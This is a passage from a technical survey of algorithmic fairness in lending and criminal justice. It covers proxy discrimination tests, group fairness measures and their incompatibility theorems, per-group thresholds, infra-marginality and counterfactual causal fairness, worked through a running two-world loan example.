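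Here π is the group's share of the whole population. Learning that someone falls in the region multiplies the odds that they belong to the group by B, a Bayes factor. Fixing B instead of the threshold T keeps the standard of evidence the same for large and small groups. With B at 19, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half the population and 37% for one that makes up 3%. A flat threshold of 95% would require a Bayes factor of about 614 for the 3% group, but only 4.75 for a group that makes up 80%.

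On the Adult data, the test flagged "husband", "wife" and birth in the Philippines, where 95% of those born were recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander. Mutual information was higher for birth in the United States, because only 1% of people born there belonged to that group. In a simulation, Sharma created a value that only 1% of people had but that multiplied the odds of belonging to the simulated group by 40. Its mutual information with that group was 0.012, compared with 0.263 for a feature that was equally revealing at its extreme but was related to the group across its whole range.

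The hard part is choosing B. In the loan example, neighbourhood multiplies the odds by 4, so it passes if B is 19 and fails if B is 3. Sharma leaves the choice to the lender and suggests using accepted features, such as credit scores, as reference points. That would be convenient for lenders, because a feature could then pass by being no more revealing than those the industry already uses.

Testing features one at a time also misses combinations, as Sharma acknowledges. The hundred weak features described earlier each multiply the odds by only 1.22, so each would pass. Weerts and colleagues give a simpler example of a boys' school that later admitted girls. Neither the school nor the graduation year alone identifies men, but the two together do. To test a set of features, Weerts and colleagues suggest training a second model to predict the protected attribute from them. It should be the same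 type as the model under examination, so that it can detect the same patterns. But in a search of many combinations and subgroups, some will look revealing by chance.

The same gap limits Sharma's remedy, which alters a flagged feature instead of deleting it. In Californian census data, deleting education from a model of who earned over $50,000 lowered its ranking accuracy from 0.896 to 0.887 (1 is perfect). One method of altering features, when it made larger changes, avoided between 51% and 89% of the loss from deletion. An altered feature reveals less about the group by itself, but a model that combines it with other features may still infer the group.

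### Looking for proxies inside the model

To measure use, an auditor can change one feature, hold the others fixed and see whether the decision changes. This is easy for a single feature but not for one that the model assembles from several others. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, deal with this by examining the program itself. They split it into an intermediate calculation p₁ and the remainder p₂, which takes the result of p₁ as an input. They then measure how closely that result, U, is associated with the protected attribute Z:

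d(U, Z) = 1 − [H(U|Z) + H(Z|U)] / H(U, Z)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The association is 1 if each variable perfectly predicts the other, and 0 if they are independent. Requiring prediction in both directions avoids some false alarms. For example, if a bank approves applicants from one mostly white zip code and one mostly Black zip code, an applicant's zip code helps predict race, but whether the applicant lives in either of the two does not.

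The influence of p₁ is the probability that the decision changes when its result for one random person x is replaced by its result for another, x′:

ι = Pr[p₂(x, p₁(x)) ≠ p₂(x, p₁(x′))]

The model has proxy use if some intermediate calculation exceeds chosen thresholds for both association and influence.

Datta and colleagues illustrate the method with a bank that hides its use of race. Suppose half the applicants live in white zip codes and half in Black ones, and half of each group wants to borrow. The bank accepts the keen applicants from white zip codes and the reluctant ones from Black zip codes. It accepts 50% of each group, so its decisions show no association with race, but the Black applicants who want loans don't get them. Inside the program, the zip code condition has an association of 1 with race. Its influence is 0.5, because half of all random swaps substitute the other kind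 of zip code, which reverses the decision.

The method requires access to the program, and it can give different results for two programs that make identical decisions, depending on how they are written. Datta and colleagues proved that no definition based only on inputs and outputs can meet four reasonable requirements, one of which is that replacing race with a perfect predictor of race should still count as using race. Under such a definition, a proxy can cancel out when one part of the calculation feeds into another.

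People also have to decide which proxies are acceptable. In a credit model trained on 125 Japanese applicants without using gender, the calculation most relevant to gender was whether the applicant had a job. Its association with gender was 0.020, against 0.005 for the whole model. Datta and colleagues note that a lender might justify using it as a business necessity.

Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, adapted the idea to models that add up weighted features, Ŷ = β₁X₁ + … + βₙXₙ. A component P is any sum α₁β₁X₁ + … + αₙβₙXₙ in which each α lies between 0 and 1, so it can include part of a feature's contribution. Association is the squared correlation between P and the protected attribute, and influence is Var(P)/Var(Ŷ). In one of their illustrations, the first feature has too little association and the second has too little influence,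 but adding 70% of the first to the second gives a component that exceeds both thresholds. They search for such components by solving an optimisation problem. A fast approximate version can prove that a model contains no proxy, though it sometimes flags a model that has none.

Equalising results across groups does not necessarily remove a proxy. Suppose a police force lowers the risk scores of some members of a disadvantaged race until the average scores match. Members whose scores stayed the same are no better off, and the original calculation is still inside the model. If average scores do differ between groups, the whole model counts as a proxy at some level of association, which makes the definition broad. The definition does not depend on why a component predicts the target, so neighbourhood counts the same in World 1 and World 2.

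### Mutual information between decisions and groups

Swisher's measure requires no access to the program or its features. It is the mutual information between the decision D and the group G, which equals the uncertainty about the decision minus the uncertainty that remains once the group is known:

I(D; G) = H(D) − H(D|G)

For a yes-or-no decision with approval rate r, the uncertainty in bits is −r log₂ r − (1 − r) log₂(1 − r). If two groups of equal size have approval rates of 80% and 20%, as in the loan example, the overall rate is 50% and the uncertainty is 1 bit. Within each group the uncertainty is 0.722 bits, so the measure is 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits.

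The same quantity can be written as an average over groups, weighted by their shares P(g):

I(D; G) = Σ P(g) [r_g log₂(r_g / r) + (1 − r_g) log₂((1 − r_g) / (1 − r))]

The expression in brackets is zero if a group's approval rate r_g equals the overall rate r, and positive otherwise. The sum is therefore zero exactly when every group has the same approval rate, which is called demographic parity. The sum measures departures from parity in bits, and it depends on the sizes of the groups. If the group with the 20% rate made up a tenth of applicants, the score would fall from 0.278 to 0.105 bits, although the selection ratio would still be 0.25.

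The measure uses only decisions and groups, so it cannot distinguish a proxy from any other source of disparity. It gives 0.278 bits in both World 1 and World 2. A bank that openly held a lottery with an 80% chance for one group and 20% for the other would get the same score without using a proxy. The bank that rejected keen applicants from Black zip codes would score zero, although its zip code condition was a perfect proxy for race.

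## Measures that compare groups, and why they conflict

The bank approves the same people in World 1 and World 2, so telling the worlds apart requires data on who repays. Many of the best-known fairness measures use such data, and the same classifier can satisfy one of them and fail another.

### Six measures and the loan example

Let D be 1 if the classifier selects a person and 0 otherwise, and let Y be 1 if the target outcome occurs. G is the person's group and S is the score. In the loan example, selection means approval and the target outcome is repayment.

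- Demographic parity: P(D=1 | G=A) = P(D=1 | G=B). The classifier selects the same share of each group.
- Conditional demographic parity: P(D=1 | X=x, G=A) = P(D=1 | X=x, G=B). It selects the same share of each group among people who match on X, a set of factors that the auditor accepts as legitimate.
- Equal opportunity: P(D=1 | Y=1, G=A) = P(D=1 | Y=1, G=B). Among people who would repay, it selects the same share of each group. This share is the true positive rate (TPR).
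- Equalised odds: equal opportunity, plus P(D=1 | Y=0, G=A) = P(D=1 | Y=0, G=B). It also selects the same share of each group among people who would default, which is the false positive rate (FPR).
- Predictive parity: P(Y=1 | D=1, G=A) = P(Y=1 | D=1, G=B). Among people it selects, the same share of each group repays. This share is the positive predictive value (PPV).
- Calibration within groups: P(Y=1 | S=s, G=A) = P(Y=1 | S=s, G=B) = s, for every score s. If a score is 0.86, then 86% of the people who have it repay, in each group.

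In lending, a false positive is a loan to someone who defaults. In criminal justice the target is usually reoffending, so a false positive is a person classed as high risk who does not reoffend.

These are the results for the bank that approves everyone in the north:

| | World 1, A | World 1, B | World 2, A | World 2, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (would repay) | 90% | 70% | 83.6% | 76.4% |
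| Approval rate | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 20% | 82% | 23% |
| False positive rate | 80% | 20% | 68% | 12% |
| Approved applicants who repay | 90% | 70% | 86% | 86% |

In World 1, 450 members of A would repay and 360 of them live in the north, which gives a true positive rate of 80%. The false positive rate is 40 out of 50, also 80%. The two rates are equal because neighbourhood carries no information about repayment within a group. A real bank would find these rates harder to calculate because it sees repayment only for people it approved.

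Demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds all fail in both worlds. Conditional demographic parity holds in both if the auditor accepts neighbourhood as a legitimate factor, because every northerner gets a loan and no southerner does. Predictive parity and calibration distinguish the worlds, because both hold in World 2, where neighbourhood affects repayment, and fail in World 1, where neighbourhood only indicates group membership.

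In World 1, though, predictive parity makes the bank look too generous to B, because the approved members of B repay at 70%, well below the bank's bar of 80%. The bank could restore calibration by giving the model each applicant's group, but it would then approve all of A and none of B.

Group measures can fail to distinguish a score that looks like profiling from one that does not. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) show this with two scenarios in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. In the first, the most accurate score combines a feature such as financial history with information about a person's group. In the second, repayment depends only on wealth, which differs between groups, and the most accurate score is simply wealth. Using the first score looks like profiling and using the second does not, but group, score and outcome have the same joint distribution in both scenarios,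 so no measure calculated from those three quantities can tell them apart. Hardt and colleagues therefore recommend using their own measures to find problems that need investigation, not to prove that a classifier is fair or unfair.

### The ideas behind the measures

Demographic parity rests on the idea that each group should receive opportunities in proportion to its size. The four-fifths rule is a looser version of it. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers demographic parity well suited to hiring and admissions but hard to justify for predictions of reoffending. *Algorithmic fairness* (2025) argues that because men commit more violent crimes than women, a tool that classed equal shares of each as dangerous would be unfair to women.

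Conditional demographic parity expresses the idea that people who are alike in relevant respects should fare alike. Huang and Hooker connect it to the tests that Colorado and New York have specified for insurers. When they held risk and geography constant, all 34 of the Illinois car insurers they studied failed, charging $34 to $158 more per year in mostly non-white zip codes. The choice of relevant factors can decide the result. An auditor in World 1 who accepts neighbourhood as a legitimate factor will find nothing wrong with a model that uses it purely as a proxy.

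Equalised odds reflects the idea that people who would behave the same way should have the same chance of selection. Equal opportunity applies this only to people with the good outcome, such as those who would repay. Predictive parity and calibration instead reflect the idea that a decision or score should mean the same thing for everyone. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, point out that without calibration, a judge or lender using the scores has a reason to treat people with the same score differently depending on their group.

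*50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) reports that researchers studying educational and employment tests had worked out most of these measures by 1976. In 1968, T. Anne Cleary defined a test as biased if the regression line fitted to everyone consistently overpredicts or underpredicts one group's performance. This criterion is close to calibration. Cleary compared SAT scores with college grades at three state-supported institutions and found little evidence of bias, but larger studies later found that the SAT overpredicted Black students' grades.

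Thorndike objected in 1971 that a test could satisfy it and still be used unfairly. He proposed equalising between groups the number selected divided by the number who would succeed. In World 2 this ratio is 400/418, or 0.96, for A and 100/382, or 0.26, for B. Meeting his criterion may require a different pass mark for each group.

The same year, Darlington put the rival criteria in a common form. Let ρ(G,Y) be the correlation between group and later performance, and ρ(S,Y) the correlation between test score and performance. The criteria then differ in the correlation they allow between group and score:

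- Cleary: ρ(G,S) = ρ(G,Y) / ρ(S,Y)
- Thorndike: ρ(G,S) = ρ(G,Y)
- a third criterion, close to equalised odds: ρ(G,S) = ρ(G,Y) × ρ(S,Y)
- a fourth, close to demographic parity: ρ(G,S) = 0

If ρ(G,Y) is 0.2 and ρ(S,Y) is 0.5, these four criteria require correlations between test and group of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. For a less accurate test, Cleary's criterion allows a stronger correlation with group, while the third allows a weaker one. Darlington proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's criteria agree only if the test predicts performance perfectly or if group and performance are uncorrelated, the same two exceptions that computer scientists found 45 years later.

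Cole proposed equal true positive rates in 1973, and Linn described equal positive predictive values without endorsing them. In 1976 Petersen and Novick added the criterion now called equalised odds. Research on such criteria then largely stopped. Several participants had concluded that each criterion encodes different values and that statistics gave no basis for choosing between them. Cole wrote in 2001 that decades of work had produced no clear procedure for avoiding unfairness.

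Computer scientists took up the subject again around 2011. Dwork and others (2012) argued that demographic parity is inadequate because a lender could satisfy it by approving well-qualified members of one group and an equal share of unqualified members of another. Hardt and colleagues added that when base rates differ, demographic parity rules out even a perfect classifier. They proposed equalised odds and equal opportunity instead, because a perfect classifier satisfies both.

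### Why unequal base rates force a choice

Chouldechova derived the modern version of the conflict while examining COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants that had equal predictive values but unequal error rates. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The classifier correctly selects TPR × p × N of them and wrongly selects FPR × (1 − p) × N. Dividing the wrong selections by the correct ones gives FPR × (1 − p) / (TPR × p). Since PPV is the share of selections that are correct, the same ratio is also (1 − PPV) / PPV. Setting the two expressions equal and rearranging gives

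FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

For group A in World 2, this is 0.836/0.164 × 0.14/0.86 × 0.823, or 0.683, which matches the table.

Now suppose the bank found a classifier for World 2 with the same PPV and the same TPR in both groups. The only factor that could still differ is p/(1 − p), which is 5.10 for A and 3.24 for B. The false positive rate for A would therefore have to be 1.57 times the rate for B. The bank can escape only if PPV is 1, meaning that nobody it approves defaults, because both false positive rates are then zero. Otherwise it can have predictive parity or equalised odds, but not both. (Both also hold if it approves nobody who would repay, but such a classifier is useless.)

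Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related theorem for scores. They replaced equal error rates with "balance", which requires that the average score among people who would repay be the same in each group, and that the average score among people who would default also be the same in each group. If a score is calibrated within groups and balanced, then either the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

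Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, give a proof that takes only a few lines. Let m₁ be the average score of people who repay and m₀ the average score of people who default. The average score in a group is p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀, and calibration makes this average equal to p. If m₁ and m₀ are the same in both groups, subtracting one group's equation from the other's leaves

p_A − p_B = (p_A − p_B) × (m₁ − m₀)

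If the base rates differ, m₁ − m₀ must be 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so everyone who repays must have a score of 1 and everyone who defaults a score of 0. The model in World 2 is calibrated but far from perfect, so balance fails. The average score of people who would repay is 0.84 in A and 0.77 in B.

Demographic parity conflicts with equalised odds for a similar reason. A group's selection rate is FPR + p × (TPR − FPR), where p is the group's base rate. If two groups have the same error rates but different base rates, their selection rates can match only if TPR equals FPR, which makes the classifier no better than random selection. For this reason, *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, 2026) recommends checking base rates before enforcing demographic parity.

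Demographic parity and calibration also conflict if parity requires both groups to have the same distribution of scores, since calibrated scores must average 83.6% in A and 76.4% in B. They can be compatible if parity applies only to a yes-or-no decision. In World 2, the bank could approve all 100 northerners from B and choose 100 of the 400 northerners from A by lottery. It would approve 20% of each group, and 86% of each group's borrowers would repay. But it would turn away 300 northerners from A who were as likely to repay as the people it approved.

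Matsui Smola and Smola also proved that a classifier satisfying any finite list of measures still violates some other measure if the groups' data differ at all. Each measure compares one average, and two distributions can agree on any finite number of averages without being the same. The theorem holds even when base rates are equal. However, under the theorem any difference in the data can count as a violation, including differences that nobody would object to. Passing a checklist of measures therefore doesn't prove that a classifier is fair, but the theorem doesn't show that every classifier is unfair in a way that matters.

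People therefore have to choose a measure, and the best choice depends on the use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads only to a second look, because the harm comes from missing someone. It suggests equal false positive rates for detention and calibration for a clinical score that a doctor reads. *Algorithmic fairness* warns that if nobody settles the choice in advance, developers can pick a measure that their classifier passes and critics can pick one that it fails.

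### Separate thresholds for each group

Hardt and colleagues showed how to reach equal opportunity or equalised odds without retraining a model. Raising the threshold lowers both the true and the false positive rate, so each group has a curve of possible pairs of rates, called an ROC curve. For equal opportunity, the lender picks a threshold for each group that gives the same true positive rate. Equalised odds is harder because both rates have to match, and the groups' curves may not meet at a point with acceptable error rates. The lender may then need to randomise some decisions, for example by approving everyone above an upper threshold and a random share of the people between it and a lower one.

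In World 2, the bank would earn the most under equalised odds by approving 54% of A's northerners at random, all of B's northerners and 29% of B's southerners. Each group would then have a true positive rate of 45% and a false positive rate of 37%. This would violate predictive parity, because 86% of A's borrowers would repay, compared with 80% of B's. If a repaid loan earns the bank 1 unit and a default costs it 4, as an 80% repayment threshold implies, its profit would fall from 150 units to 61.

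In World 1, the same procedure leaves the bank with nothing better than a lottery that gives everyone an equal chance, and its profit falls to zero. Neighbourhood was useful there only as a clue to group, and equalised odds removes that use. In World 2, neighbourhood keeps some of its value because it also distinguishes people within each group. Equalised odds is not satisfied in either world at first, but the profit lost in achieving it shows how much of the model's value came from sorting by group.

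For this adjustment, the bank must know each past borrower's group to calculate the rates, and each new applicant's group to know which threshold or lottery applies. A model that never receives race therefore cannot apply a threshold that depends on it. In the example, two southerners with the same score get different treatment, since only the member of B has a chance of a loan.

US law makes it risky to use separate thresholds for each group. In 1981 the US Employment Service began converting test scores into percentiles within each ethnic group, which has the same effect as separate thresholds. Congress banned the practice in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. Public bodies also face a constitutional problem. Banks and colleagues describe how the Supreme Court has stopped distinguishing between racial classifications that maintain a hierarchy and those meant to dismantle one.

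Hardt and colleagues tested the thresholds on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. They assumed that a lender profits from customers with at least an 82% chance of avoiding default. With one threshold for everyone, the lender kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, but among people who would not have defaulted, Black people qualified much less often than white or Asian people. The lender kept 92.8% under equal opportunity, 80.2% under equalised odds and 69.8% under demographic parity. Equalised odds reduced profit because the scores predicted default less well for some groups, and the lender had to classify everyone as poorly as the group hardest to classify.

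### Error rates and the spread of risk

World 2 also illustrates the main objection to comparing error rates. The bank applies one rule to everyone, and northerners repay at 86% whichever group they belong to. The true positive rates still differ, at 82% and 23%, only because more members of A live in the north. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that a gap like this reflects how risk is distributed within each group more than how the bank makes decisions.

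To tell whether a bank holds two groups to the same standard, one should look at the margin, meaning the applicants it only just approves. Error rates are averages that include people far from the margin, so they can differ between groups even when the standard is the same. This problem is called infra-marginality, and it also affects predictive parity. Suppose a bank approves everyone with at least an 80% chance of repaying, and most approved members of group A have a 95% chance while most approved members of group B have an 85% chance. A's borrowers will repay more often, even though the bank applied the same threshold to both groups.

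Economists encountered this problem when studying human decisions. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) credits Gary Becker with the outcome test, which compares the success rates of decisions across groups. If minority borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, the lender may have held them to a stricter standard. In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) developed an alternative that jointly estimates each group's decision threshold and risk distribution. They applied it to 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that the simpler outcome test could mislead in practice.

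Corbett-Davies and Goel prefer a single threshold applied to the most accurate estimates of risk. Suppose detaining a defendant causes harm c, and preventing a violent crime brings benefit b. Detaining someone whose probability of committing such a crime is r is worthwhile if r × b is greater than c, so the threshold is c/b. At a threshold of 25%, society accepts four detentions to prevent one crime. The idea resembles a 1966 definition by the psychologist Robert Guion, who wrote that people equally likely to succeed in a job should be equally likely to be hired.

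They then calculated that equal false positive rates in Broward County, Florida, where 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested for violent offences, would require risk thresholds of 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. (The paper gives these two thresholds the other way round, but its argument that white defendants would face the stricter standard only works in this order.) The county would detain white defendants who posed too little risk to justify it and release higher-risk Black defendants, whose likely victims often live in Black communities. Both groups could therefore be worse off than under a single threshold of 25%.

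Hardt and colleagues defend equal error rates on the grounds that they give lenders a reason to collect better data. Under a single threshold, reliable borrowers in a small group may be refused loans because the lender can't identify them. Under equalised odds or equal opportunity, the lender loses profit if it predicts poorly for that group. Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that a group can have a higher false positive rate even when the model's information about it is no worse. In Broward County, their model had a much higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for white defendants, yet ranked Black defendants by risk slightly better (0.76 against 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing). They could equalise the false positive rates by blurring Black defendants' scores, but this reduced the ranking accuracy for that group to 0.57, barely better than chance.

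That example weakens the case for equalising false positive rates alone. It does less damage to the case for equalised odds, because blurring the scores also meant detaining fewer of the Black defendants who would have reoffended, and equalised odds constrains that rate too. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) proves that, within a margin, the original problem of infra-marginality is smaller for more accurate classifiers. With perfect prediction, everyone's risk would be either 0 or 1, and error rates would be zero for every group.

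The single-threshold rule also depends on good estimates of risk. The neighbourhood model in World 2 is calibrated and treats everyone alike, but its estimates are coarse, and the gap between its true positive rates (82% and 23%) is a reason to look for better features. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that a threshold may need to vary if detention harms one community more than another. So a gap in error rates doesn't prove that a bank used a double standard, but a bank that applies the same threshold to everyone may still be relying on poor estimates.

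Ordinary people seem to care about the causes of a disparity as well as the rates, but none of the six measures includes information about causes. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 participants about a hypothetical medical model, varying how well it performed for different groups and how much training data was available. The participants did not equate fairness with equal statistics, and their judgements depended on what they believed had caused the disparity. The study was small and covered only one scenario.

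### When the conflict is mild

The theorems concern exact equality, which few people would insist on. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, counted how many combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and positive predictive value are possible when each may differ slightly between groups. On their grid of whole percentages, the number rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of ten points. With a tolerance of five points, many combinations remained as long as the base rates differed by less than about 20 points, and there were more when both rates were near 50%.

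This is consistent with a proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that a score can come close to satisfying all three of their conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. How close to equal or perfect depends on how far the score may depart from the conditions, and for many purposes a gap of 10 or 15 points in base rates may be small enough.

Bell and colleagues then looked at five real datasets. For loan defaults in Taiwan, where the base rates were 21% for women and 24% for men, they could meet all the constraints however many people they selected. For a mathematics test in Ukraine, with base rates of 40% in rural areas and 28% in urban ones, they could do so when selecting 5% to 90% of students. They found no solution for a German test with rates of 27% and 9%, or for a Ukrainian-language test on which the rates for boys and girls were only 6.4 points apart,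 at 10.7% and 4.3%.

These experiments show less than the title suggests. The researchers already knew the outcomes and used them to search for a set of people whose selection would satisfy the constraints. A lender has to choose before it knows who will repay, and the features in its data may not be enough to find such a set. Also, when people are divided by both race and sex, the largest gap in base rates is at least as wide as when they are divided by either alone, which leaves fewer solutions.

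Whether a classifier passes also depends on the kind of tolerance. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) distinguishes limits on the difference between two rates from limits on their ratio. Suppose two groups have base rates of 20% and 10%, and a classifier has a PPV of 70% and a TPR of 50% in both. By Chouldechova's identity, the false positive rates are 5.4% and 2.4%. They differ by three points, so the classifier passes a test that allows a five-point difference. But it would fail a ratio test like the four-fifths rule, because an innocent person in the first group is more than twice as likely to be flagged.

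Applying different measures at different stages can also reduce the conflict. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes work by Reich and Vijaykumar, who keep the scores calibrated but require equal error rates only of the final decisions, and identify the conditions under which scores can meet both requirements. It also describes a model by Jung and others in which people decide whether to obey the law partly in response to the classification rule. In this model, if the evidence about behaviour is equally informative for each group, the rule that minimises crime also equalises error rates. That result depends on people knowing the rule and responding to it, and it does not also provide predictive parity.

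Changing the data until the base rates match would, in theory, remove the conflict. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a study in which Sariola and others resampled hiring data to do this. The standard measures then appeared to show parity, but a disparity of about 10% remained when the researchers used data from an audit study instead.

When a group is small, an apparent gap may be noise. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, found that fixed cut-offs often flag small groups by chance and miss real disparities in large ones. If a classifier approves 6 of 10 people in one group and 80 of 100 in another, the selection ratio is 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule, but two more approvals in the small group would have made the rates equal. Ferrara recommends statistical tests that take group size into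 account. Huang and Hooker would also require firms to show that any gap lies within a set tolerance, and would allow a third verdict of "insufficient information" when the sample is too small to decide.

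## Tests that ask what would have happened to the same person

The six measures in the previous section compare one group with another. The tests in this section compare each person with a hypothetical version of the same person who belongs to a different group. If that version would have received a different decision, group membership helped cause the actual decision. An analyst has to assume what else about the person would have been different, and researchers usually set out those assumptions in a causal graph.

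### Drawing a causal graph

A causal graph joins variables with arrows, each of which means that changing the first variable can change the second. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) recounts the usual example, graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. Within departments, however, women did about as well as men and sometimes slightly better. More women had applied to departments with few places for each applicant.

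A simple graph of this case has four variables and four arrows:

- sex → department choice
- department choice → decision
- qualifications → decision
- sex → decision

The dispute is over the last arrow, which would mean that staff treated equally qualified men and women in the same department differently. The effect along this arrow is called the direct effect of sex, and the effect through department choice is an indirect effect. Leaving out an arrow is also an assumption. This graph has no arrow from sex to qualifications, which means we assume that sex does not affect them.

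The arrows represent equations. The decision, for instance, is some function of sex, department, qualifications and background factors, meaning everything else that affects it. An intervention replaces one of these equations with a fixed value. For example, do(department = history) means that everyone has to apply to the history department. This is different from looking at people who chose history, because they may differ from other applicants in many ways. Tschantz makes the same distinction for parole. The reconviction rate among prisoners whom a model classed as safe measures the model's accuracy, but the rate if everyone were released would be the result of an intervention.

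### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed that a person's chance of each decision should be the same as it would have been in another group. For a yes-or-no decision D, this means

P(D_g = 1 | X = x, G = g) = P(D_g′ = 1 | X = x, G = g)

Both sides describe people who really belong to group g and have features x. D_g′ is the decision they would have received if their group had been g′ and everything that group membership affects had changed accordingly.

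The bank that approves only northerners can illustrate the calculation. In that example, 80% of group A and 20% of group B live in the north. Suppose each applicant has a background factor U, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Members of A live in the north if U is below 0.8, and members of B do so if U is below 0.2. Take a member of B who lives in the south:

1. Infer the person's background factors. Since this applicant lives in the south, U is between 0.2 and 1.
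2. Change the attribute. The applicant now belongs to A, but U stays the same.
3. Recompute everything else. As a member of A, the applicant would live in the north if U is below 0.8. That is three-quarters of the possible range, so the chance of approval is 75%.

The bank actually rejected this applicant, so its rule is not counterfactually fair. The result is the same in World 1 and World 2 because the calculation does not use repayment.

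The 75% figure depends on an assumption that nobody can check. The chance would be 80% if where a person would live as a member of A were unrelated to where they would live as a member of B, and both assumptions fit the same data. Kusner and colleagues accept that such assumptions are generally unfalsifiable, even with experiments, and recommend treating them as provisional conjectures. They still prefer this definition to one based on the average effect of group membership, because that average could be zero even with strong discrimination against half the people and in favour of the other half.

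The simplest way to satisfy the definition is to use only features that the protected attribute does not affect, but there may be few or none. The alternative is to estimate the background factors and predict from those. Kusner and colleagues give the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else. If the preference for red is X = αR + βU, where R is race and U is aggression, and accident risk is γU, then a regression on both car colour and race gives

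prediction = (γ/β)(X − αR) = γU

The model uses the driver's race to remove the effect of race on car colour, so that what remains reflects only aggression. A model without race can't make this correction, so it overcharges drivers from the racial group that more often owns cars in the colour aggressive drivers prefer. In this case, leaving out the protected attribute makes the prediction unfair.

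Kusner and colleagues also tried the method on 21,790 students at 163 American law schools, predicting first-year grades from college grades and entrance exam scores. They assumed that race and sex affect all three. One of their fair models inferred a hidden variable they called knowledge. The other predicted college grades and exam scores from race and sex, and used only the differences between the actual and predicted values. The fair models had root-mean-square errors of 0.929 and 0.918, compared with 0.894 for a model that simply omitted race and sex and 0.873 for one that included them.

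The researchers then simulated students with their race or sex changed. Both ordinary models' predictions shifted with race but hardly at all with sex, which had little effect on grades or exam scores in the simulation. The simulated students came from the researchers' own causal model, so the experiment indicates how much accuracy is lost by requiring fairness if that model is right, but it doesn't test the model.

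### Intervening on the proxy

Nobody can run an experiment that changes an applicant's race, but an employer can change the name on an application. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, therefore define proxy discrimination by intervening on the proxy instead. The analyst first labels as a proxy some variable W that the protected attribute affects and that should not influence the decision. There is no proxy discrimination based on W if, for any two values w and w′,

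P(D | do(W = w)) = P(D | do(W = w′))

Under this definition, influence from the protected attribute is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy. Kilbertus and colleagues also define unresolved discrimination, under which every path of arrows from the attribute to the decision is suspect unless it passes through a "resolving variable", one that the attribute affects in a way the analyst accepts. Suppose Berkeley had based admissions only on department and qualifications. That rule would involve no unresolved discrimination if department choice is a resolving variable, but it would be proxy discrimination if department choice is a proxy.

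Data alone cannot show whether unresolved discrimination is present. Kilbertus and colleagues proved this using two scenarios from Hardt and colleagues that produce identical data. In one, group affects the score only through a resolving variable. In the other, group also affects the score in a way that bypasses that variable.

A small example shows how a decision can pass the proxy test and fail counterfactual fairness. Suppose an employer scores applicants on their attendance in earlier jobs. Let G be 1 for group B and 0 for group A, and suppose that

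distance from the city centre = 4 + 6G + U₁ miles

attendance = 90 − 5G − 2 × distance + U₂ points

Members of B live further out, and each mile lowers attendance by two points. They also lose another five points, perhaps because their earlier employers gave them less predictable shifts. The employer labels distance a proxy and hires anyone who scores at least 88.

Take a member of B who lives 10 miles out and has an attendance of 65, so both background factors are zero. The table gives this applicant's score under three formulas, first as things are, then after moving to 4 miles out, and then as a member of A:

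| Scoring formula | Actual | Moved to 4 miles | Member of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance alone | 65 | 77 | 82 |
| Attendance + 2 × distance | 85 | 85 | 90 |
| Attendance + 2 × distance + 5 for members of B | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Scoring on attendance alone fails both tests, even though the employer never looks at distance. The formula that adds two points per mile cancels the effect of distance, so it passes the proxy test. It still fails counterfactual fairness, because the applicant would have been hired if they had been a member of A. The formula that adds five points for members of B passes both tests, but the employer has to use group membership to calculate it.

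The corrections work only if the equations are right. An employer that regressed attendance on distance alone would overestimate the effect of each mile, because applicants who live further out are more often members of B, who have lower attendance for a reason other than distance. Kilbertus and colleagues warn against doing this. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) also notes that both definitions require a valid causal graph.

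### Deciding which paths are fair

Path-specific fairness lets an analyst accept some influences of a protected attribute and forbid others. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, give an example from college admissions. Race affects applicants' educational opportunities, which affect their preparation. Opportunities also affect test scores independently of preparation, for example through access to test coaching. A college might accept the influence through preparation but not through coaching. The analyst would then calculate the score each applicant would have had with another group's access to coaching but their own preparation, and check whether this changes the share of such applicants admitted.

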